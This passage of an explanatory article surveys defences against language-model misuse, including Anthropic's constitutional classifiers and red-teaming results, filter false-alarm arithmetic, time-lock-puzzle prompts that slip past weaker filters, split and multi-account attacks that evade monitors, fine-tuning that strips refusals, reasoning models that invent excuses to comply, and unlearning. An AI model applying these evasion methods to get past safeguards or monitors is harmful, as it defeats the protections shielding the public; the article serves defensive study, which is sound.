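Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody knows how to extract a model's harmful component, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. When they prompted the original model with text from this copy, its behaviour changed after roughly three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. The model's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

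This gives some support to the mixture picture, but the behaviours tested were agreeableness and attitudes to immigration. A model that picks up a disagreeable tone from its prompt won't necessarily give useful help with a weapon. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while dangerous instructions usually take many sentences.

A harmful prompt still exists under a weaker version of the second condition, in which the evidence from each new sentence shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the prompt's length. However, the required length then grows with the square of the logarithm. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, reducing α from one in a million to one in a trillion would lengthen the prompt from about 12 sentences to 39. If the total evidence from the prompt had a limit, the theorem would not apply to a model with a small enough α.

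Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long texts from the harmful component would work as the prompt, but users have no access to that component, so the proof does not establish that they could find one. The stand-in experiment shows that an approximation of the component can be good enough, at least for an open model and the behaviours tested. It does not show how hard the search would be against a commercial system.

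A filter might also catch the prompt. The prompts in the proof consist of text typical of the harmful component, which is often what input filters are designed to detect. The theorem does not guarantee that an innocent-looking prompt would change the model's behaviour. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to the New York Times about the company's layers of protection: "Bypassing one doesn’t bypass the others."

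Filters have limits too, and researchers have stated some of them as theorems. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports experiments in which harmful output fell as filters did more work but levelled off above zero. The researchers identified harmful output by looking for keywords, so some of what remained may have been harmless.

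### Training against attacks

Adversarial training for language models follows the same idea as for images, but developers have no equivalent of the 3% limit on each colour value. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that the method requires knowing which changes an attacker might make. In practice, developers train against known jailbreaks and attackers then find new ones, which the researchers compare to whack-a-mole.

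Training nearly closed off role-play attacks on Claude v1.3, but a determined user could still get past its safeguards with other kinds of jailbreak. The strongest role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tested worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the 32 requests and on Claude for none, apparently because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. However, Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format.

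Even for images, where the changes an attacker may make are clearly defined, the gains have come with drawbacks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the strongest model that Zaremba and colleagues cite correctly identified 83.9% of unaltered pictures, but 71% when an attacker could change each colour value by at most about 1.6%.

### Reasoning about a safety policy

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, developers give a capable reasoning model a request and the policy for that kind of request. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and developers fine-tune the same model or a weaker one on the results.

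The benefit depends on whether the reasoning affects the decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this in four open reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. Using the model's internal state at the very first token of its reasoning, a simple detector could predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. (Balanced accuracy gives refusals and compliant answers equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.)

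Deciding early can be reasonable, since many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. But the reasoning that followed rarely changed the outcome. When the researchers held the first fifth of the reasoning constant, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Passages in which a model seemed to weigh both sides mostly came when the decision was already almost certain.

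The researchers also compared the models' answers with and without reasoning. For 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests, reasoning did not change the model's usual decision to comply or refuse. With reasoning, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, so none became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Existing methods for making models reason about safety either had little effect or reduced harmful answers largely by making the models refuse more overall.

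These results weaken the assumption that visible reasoning makes a model safer. But they come from small models and deliberately difficult requests, so visible reasoning may improve safety more in larger commercial models.

### More computing at answer time

A related defence is to let a model reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues varied how much computing OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used before answering, without training them on the attacks in the study. On tasks with clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring an inserted instruction to answer 42, more computing usually reduced the attacker's success rate, often to nearly zero. In a few cases the success rate rose at first as computing increased, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

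The method did not reliably help with requests for harmful information. Attackers often worded requests so that answering them did not clearly break the rules, and even human graders disagreed about some of the answers. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule but cannot make a vague rule precise, which is the difficulty Rando and colleagues raised about defining harm. This defence may therefore work better where a developer can state exactly what the model must not do.

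Extra reasoning may also work best when combined with adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust. The paper's explanation is that a model can follow safety instructions better when an attack resembles its training data, and adversarial training makes this true of more attacks.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning can also make smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust, as long as attackers cannot see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A company can hide the reasoning of a model it hosts, though Wu and Xiang warn that attackers may be able to extract it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can see its reasoning.

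## Filters that screen requests and answers

A developer that relies on refusal training has to control what a model will write in response to any prompt. With a filter, the developer's task is narrower. It has to recognise harmful exchanges, and can then block an answer even if the model was willing to give it. A jailbreak must now do two things at once:

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model gives it) × P(filter misses it, given that the model gave it)

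A disguise heavy enough to get a request past the filter may also confuse the model. Developers can also retrain a filter, or make it stricter, without changing the main model, which could cause side effects elsewhere. But most filters are themselves neural networks trained on examples, so they can generalise badly for the same reasons as the models they guard.

### Building a filter from written rules

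Anthropic's filters have the most detailed public record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the first generation.

1. **Write the rules.** Researchers list the kinds of content that the filter should allow and block. They call this list a constitution, though it is separate from the statement of values that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
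2. **Generate examples.** A model trained to be helpful, with no training to refuse, writes requests of every kind on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. **Vary them.** Software translates and rephrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless text from other sources.
4. **Train two classifiers.** One reads the user's request and the other reads the model's answer.

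Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so the output classifier must assess unfinished answers. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold. When a new threat appears, the researchers can edit the rules and generate new training data. Without the list of allowed content, the classifiers would block far more harmless requests.

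### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a safeguard fail. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

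Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. With a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the novice would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. The paper uses a similar model and calls it illustrative, since it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. The model also leaves out what a novice could learn elsewhere.

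An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even across all of that participant's reports. The researchers estimated the total effort at about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

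The prototype was far too strict for real use, however, and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Imperfect grading also makes it look weaker than it was. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants had reworded a question into something milder or drawn out a very long answer that scored points for its length. On the other hand, participants earned their payment once an answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

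The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks not used in training from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant. But Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

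In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four participants got past all eight questions, all in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. The most successful methods included encoded text, role-play and substituted words.

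The challenge was easier than real misuse in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real misuser would have to try the instructions to find out, and so would lack much of the feedback that makes a search fast. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and patch the weaknesses those people found. Even so, a participant found a universal jailbreak within the week.

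### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble. They could also get the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question.

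Such disguises can make the model less capable. In tests with two attacks of this sort, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. But such a large gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

The researchers responded by replacing the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request. They compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by more than half, but luck could explain much of the difference, since the older rate would have produced only about four in 226,000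 queries.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it, in an arrangement they call a cascade. The cheaper classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic in this version. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive without annoying many users. OpenAI has used a similar two-stage design in which the first stage checks only the topic. Together with newer models and other savings, the cascade cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

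In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the main model's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

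A simple rule for training a probe to judge unfinished answers would penalise it for rating a harmless opening paragraph as harmless if the answer later became harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the parts of an answer that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not trigger it.

The probe sends suspicious exchanges to an exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. In December 2025, the researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have refused. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the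 system requires about 1% extra computation.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability. At the first design's rate, they would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the final system is stronger.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, that Anthropic describes. The 0.38% figure was a rise in refusals in a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of that traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The fall in cost is much less doubtful.

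### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50,000 | 99,949,900 | 99,999,900 |

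The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

95 / (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.19%

or about one in 530. The number of harmful requests is invented, but the two rates are close to those that Anthropic has published, though for different versions of its system.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does with flagged exchanges. If it only blocks the answer, one harmless request in 2,000 fails, and most users will never notice. If it closed the account or called the police, it would act against more than 500 innocent people for each person who had misused the model. Having staff read every flagged exchange would take over 4,000 hours at five minutes each. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

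Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than single ones. If false alarms were random, an ordinary user who sent 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of triggering at least one, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering three. But false alarms aren't random, and a toxicologist may trigger the filter every working day, so a company that acts on repeated flags also has to know something about its users.

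Some common measures of a filter's accuracy depend on the share of test examples that are harmful, which is usually much larger than the share in real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore measures how much harm a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, set at 10% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million harmless conversations would have 10 million false alarms, so a good score on this test does not show that a monitor is practical at that scale.

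### Prompts that a weaker filter cannot recognise

A filter has to run on much less computing power than the model it guards, or few developers would use it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can be a weakness. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing.

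The standard puzzle asks for repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time:

solution = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. But n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and the puzzle's maker can use them to replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and reaches 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the solver may need hours to find what the maker can still compute in a moment.

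In the proof, a sender uses such a puzzle to encode a harmful request as digits that look random. The sender then generates an ordinary-looking prompt with a text-generating program, using these digits in place of the random numbers that normally determine its choice of words. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

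This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof.
- The filter has much less computing power than the model.
- The filter cannot read the model's internal state.
- The model has a special mode in which it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. The theorem shows that filters of this kind must fail for some possible model, which Ball and colleagues built for the proof and admit is contrived, but not that they must fail for Claude or ChatGPT. The researchers reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outside body may have to filter models it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for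 all of them. This is a good argument for giving regulators access to a model's internals, but it has less force against a developer that filters its own model.

The 2026 version also includes a small experiment on the underlying weakness, in which 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts got past Llama Guard 2, an open filter with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers encoded the prompts in simple ways, between 66% and 88% got past. A capable model can often decode text that a small filter can't. Wei and colleagues found the same mismatch between a model's abilities and its refusal training. The filters tested are small and old, so the exact figures don't apply to current commercial ones.

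Under the theorem, a filter could still work if it had computing power comparable to the model's and access to its internals, and Ball and colleagues conclude that it needs both. Anthropic's probe partly meets these conditions with little extra computing, because it reads the results of computing that the main model has already done. If the model has decoded a hidden request, its activations may reveal that. A probe is not guaranteed to find the signal, but the theorem does not rule it out.

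A filter on the answer can also catch what a filter on the prompt missed. A second theorem covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but it assumes that recognising the harm takes much more computing than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem applies better to harms such as the concealed consequences of a business plan than to weapon instructions in plain language.

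### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Even a filter that judged every conversation correctly would miss some misuse, because someone can ask several harmless questions and combine the answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Ransomware is made of functions that ordinary software also uses, and a user can request each one in a separate conversation. There is then no reason for a filter that checks one conversation at a time to block any of the answers.

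The researchers acknowledge that the user must know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any text from single letters, but a user who knows which letters to ask for already knows the text. The practical question is how much the model's answers add to what the user already knew.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure this. If p is the probability that the user gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question, then

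leakage = p after × log(p after / p before)

If p, the probability that the user is right, rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 2, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the user is still almost certain to be wrong, and the leakage is only about 0.02.

In one experiment, a small open model took the role of the misuser. It split multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into parts and sent them to a larger model protected by a filter. With a Llama model as the misuser, average leakage on biology was 0.59, compared with 0.28 for an established jailbreak method, and the filter raised fewer flags. The advantage was not statistically significant in every comparison. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is also far easier than making a weapon.

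Under the theory, if each answer leaks at most ε and the answers meet certain independence conditions, k answers leak at most k × ε in total. A developer can therefore guarantee safety by making ε small, but honest users then get less useful answers. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit, and the developer wants no more than 1 unit to leak over 20 questions. Then ε must be 0.05. The simplest scheme that achieves this gives the real answer 5% of the time and a blank the other 95%.

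Glukhov and colleagues prove that other schemes also face a trade-off. Reducing what a misuser can learn also reduces what an honest user can learn about the same things, although an honest user who needs different knowledge may lose little. To use the guarantee, a developer would also need to know the worst possible leak from a single answer and what the user already knew, but developers rarely know both.

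These results apply to defences that treat each exchange separately. A developer can still check who its users are, reserve some abilities for trusted customers, limit the number of questions or look for patterns across conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023 treating the problem as one of computer security, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

Researchers have since tested monitors that look for such patterns. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, some of which split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests within one conversation. Their proposed monitors, which judge the AI agent's actions, ranked a random harmful transcript of this kind above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. Timing was a bigger problem, and it matters because an alarm raised after data has been stolen can't undo the theft. A monitor's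 first alarm counted as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the task. Every monitor did poorly by this standard on split-up tasks.

Someone misusing a model can also spread the requests over several accounts. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used Claude against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. The company later identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, reproduced this kind of attack on cybersecurity exercises. It could take more than twice as many actions as other attacks before a standard monitor detected it.

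Their defence groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews its members together. About 99% of requests see almost no extra delay. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it, and mixed the attacks with different amounts of harmless traffic:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
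|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouping | 66% | 1.5% |

Both monitors caught less when harmful conversations were rarer, and the earlier example had a million harmless requests for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues say that grouping does not solve the problem, and that its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. In two months of red-teaming, grouping also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

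### Layers that fail together

Anthropic compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The layers work well together only if the holes don't line up. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, as in the earlier three-layer example, only 0.1% of harmful requests get through. But if half of each filter's misses are common to all three, perhaps because the filters were trained on the same examples, those shared misses let through 5% of harmful requests. Each filter also misses another 5% on its own, but the other two catch almost all of these. The total is about 5.01%, fifty times as much as before. Adding a fourth filter with the same shared misses would barely change the total, while reducing the shared part from half of each filter's misses to a tenth would lower it to about 1.1%.

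Real filters fall somewhere between these cases. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of attacks from their first red-teaming programme and measured how many succeeded as they added layers. With refusal training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Each added layer caught most of what the previous ones had missed, so their failures can't have overlapped completely. The starting figure was low because many attackers had changed the questions into milder ones. Even against a model with no refusal training, only 16% of the attacks succeeded.

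Ball and colleagues found more overlap when they used one filter twice. Llama Guard let through 34% of jailbreak prompts, then 59% to 67% of the answers to the prompts it had let through, depending on the model that wrote them. As a result, 20% to 23% of attempts passed both checks. Two independent checks that each missed 34% would have let through about 12%. Some of the answers may have been harmless, so this comparison probably overstates the overlap.

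Filters that use different kinds of evidence should be less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads a model's activations, and found that its scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, although all of them were trained on much the same data.

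The effect of adding a filter also depends on how the developer connects it to the others. When any filter can block a request, each new one reduces misses but adds false alarms. In a cascade, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flagged, which reduces false alarms but adds misses. A cascade therefore saves money and avoids needless refusals, but by itself it cannot catch harmful exchanges that the first stage let through.

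Filters can also fail when the classifier works correctly, because they depend on the software that connects them to the model. During the first red-teaming programme, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Overlap measured on a fixed set of attacks may also understate the overlap in real use. In the example above, only one harmful request in twenty gets past all three filters. But people who find such a request will send it again and share it with others, so these requests will make up a growing proportion of attacks.

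## When users can retrain the model, and whether dangerous knowledge can be removed

Filters and account bans do not restrict someone who has a model's weights. The only remaining obstacle is what the model learned in training, and fine-tuning can change that. Because refusals are easy to train away, researchers have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. The best methods so far make that knowledge harder to restore, but restoring it is still not very expensive.

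### Why refusals are easy to train away

Suppose a model can either comply with a harmful request or refuse it. Let p be the probability that it complies, and let z be the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If fine-tuning adjusts z directly, each example of compliance changes it by

change in z = η × (1 − p)

where η is the size of the training step. The more firmly the model refuses, the closer p is to zero and the harder each example pushes. In the earlier reward example, post-training cut p to about 0.005%, which makes z about −10. If η is 0.1, about 110 steps bring the odds back to even. Refusal training that made p a million times smaller would raise this only to about 250 steps.

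Real fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights at once, so these step counts are only illustrative. But they show why making a refusal much stronger may make it only slightly harder to undo. Training on a few examples also has a large effect, because a model that learns to comply with some harmful requests tends to comply with others, and it already knows the answers. If a model lacks the knowledge, whoever retrains it has to teach it that knowledge too.

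In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo the refusals of leading chat models, and that even harmless training data could weaken them. Those models are now obsolete, but the problem persists. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The researchers conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them harder.

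Nor can developers recall the copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b alone has over 3 million downloads a month.

### Losing safety by accident

Many people fine-tune models for innocent purposes, such as answering questions about a company's products, but this can also weaken the models' refusals. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 ordinary examples that contained neither harmful material nor refusals. The models had complied with almost none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning, but complied with up to 85.7% afterwards. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

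Guo and colleagues compared examples that pull the weights in a direction that conflicts strongly with safety training, examples with little conflict, and a random selection. All three sets did similar damage, so screening out the few unusual, high-conflict examples that other researchers had blamed would not have prevented it. Two gentler training methods reduced the damage from small datasets but protected less well as the datasets grew.

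Training a model to reason can have a similar effect. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained further on subjects such as mathematics and programming. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. The researchers set a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, so some of these answers may have been of little use to a criminal.

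In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, the model's written reasoning contained an excuse that the user never gave. When asked how to steal customers' card details, for example, one model assumed the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. The models could still recognise harm. When asked to classify the requests, they correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the users had asked for nothing harmful.

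Developers can repair accidental damage to a model's refusals with few extra training examples. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model then refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned roughly as well as before. Guo and colleagues also restored refusals with a few safety examples. A developer acting in good faith can therefore avoid most of the damage by testing for it and adding such examples, but someone who wants to remove the refusals has no reason to add them.

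### Fine-tuning through a provider

Users can retrain a model without having its weights if the provider offers a fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning undoes safeguards used such services.

Providers can inspect a customer's training examples, but that can't be enough. Guo and colleagues' results show that harmless examples also weaken refusals, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues' experiment showed that someone can design harmful training data to look innocent. Providers can also mix safety examples into every customer's data, test the retrained model before making it available, and keep their filters running. Fine-tuning doesn't affect a filter that reads only text, but it can change the model's activations, so a probe that reads them may need retraining.

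### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are a greater concern because they are not far behind closed ones in capability. In mid-2026, AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

If other dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, filters on a closed model can keep most misusers from using an ability for only a few months, until an open model has it too. That delay can still be useful, for example if software companies use it to fix flaws found with the closed model.

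Even when a closed model's safeguards work, people can also use its answers to make open models more capable of harm. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, an online summary of research, describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned open models on harmless answers from well-guarded closed models. This narrowed the gap in harmful abilities between the open and closed models by up to 71%.

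### Unlearning

RMU, a leading unlearning method, erases a subject by changing the model's activations. Training pushes the activations for text on that subject towards a random pattern and keeps those for other text close to what they were. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction.

These methods can do very well on ordinary tests. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), circuit breaking lowered scores on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology slightly more than filtering the pretraining data did. But the protection from circuit breaking quickly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Those articles can't have taught the model the missing biology, so circuit breaking must have left that knowledge in the model.

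Retraining on the unwanted subject is harder to interpret as a test, because any model will learn something from it. The fair comparison is with a model pretrained without that subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) made this comparison in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. To match an ordinary model, a 1.8-billion-parameter model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed about a thirteenth of the fine-tuning text that their best model pretrained on filtered data needed. The difference between the two methods grew with model size.

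*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a third method, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible when predicting text on the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens undid most of the effect.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Another approach is to prepare the model for an attack on its weights. The best-known method is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material. It then adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack will achieve less. In simplified form, the aim is to minimise

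error on ordinary tasks + c × harmful ability after k steps of simulated attack

where c sets how much weight the developer gives to resistance. Like adversarial training against jailbreaks, this prepares the model for the attacks that the developer simulated. A real attacker can train for longer or in a different way.

O'Brien and colleagues report that two independent teams tested TAR, and both found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR because it was expensive and delicate. They instead tested a similar method that combined circuit breaking with a form of training that disturbs the model's activations to provoke harmful answers. They write that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, have consistently undone existing methods of this kind.

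### Confining an ability to parts that can be deleted

Gradient routing begins in pretraining. The developer reserves a part of the network for each of several subjects and steers what the model learns about a subject into the matching part. Deleting that part should then remove the model's ability in that subject.

Roland and colleagues' version, called GRAM, adds small modules alongside a large core in each layer of the network. The output of a layer is

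output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on and always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. The software sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the core gets used to working with and without it.

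The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. When the module for one subject was switched off, the model was about as weak on that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out, and about as good on the rest. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run provides 2⁴ = 16 models, whereas filtering would take 16 runs to produce them.

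GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. When half of the training data had no labels, Roland and colleagues found that GRAM left a model as good at predicting text on the unwanted subject as one given 60% of an ordinary training run. With filtering, the figure was 85%. They think this is because a module that has started to specialise also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text, but they have not tested this directly.

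Even 60% may seem high for a subject the model isn't supposed to know. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with any subject. Among models with up to 5 billion parameters, both GRAM and filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models.

However, their retraining test used only about half a million tokens, which they describe as modelling a limited adversary, and they expect a more determined one to recover some of the ability. They also don't know whether the modules would stay separate after post-training.

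### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They focused on biological threats and built a two-stage filter.

1. **Keywords.** The software flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list. A language model had drawn up the list from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Roughly nine documents in ten pass this stage and need no further check.
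2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the flagged documents and rejects those that contain the unwanted knowledge.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers tried two versions of the filter. The stronger one skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker one used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 5% of the documents.

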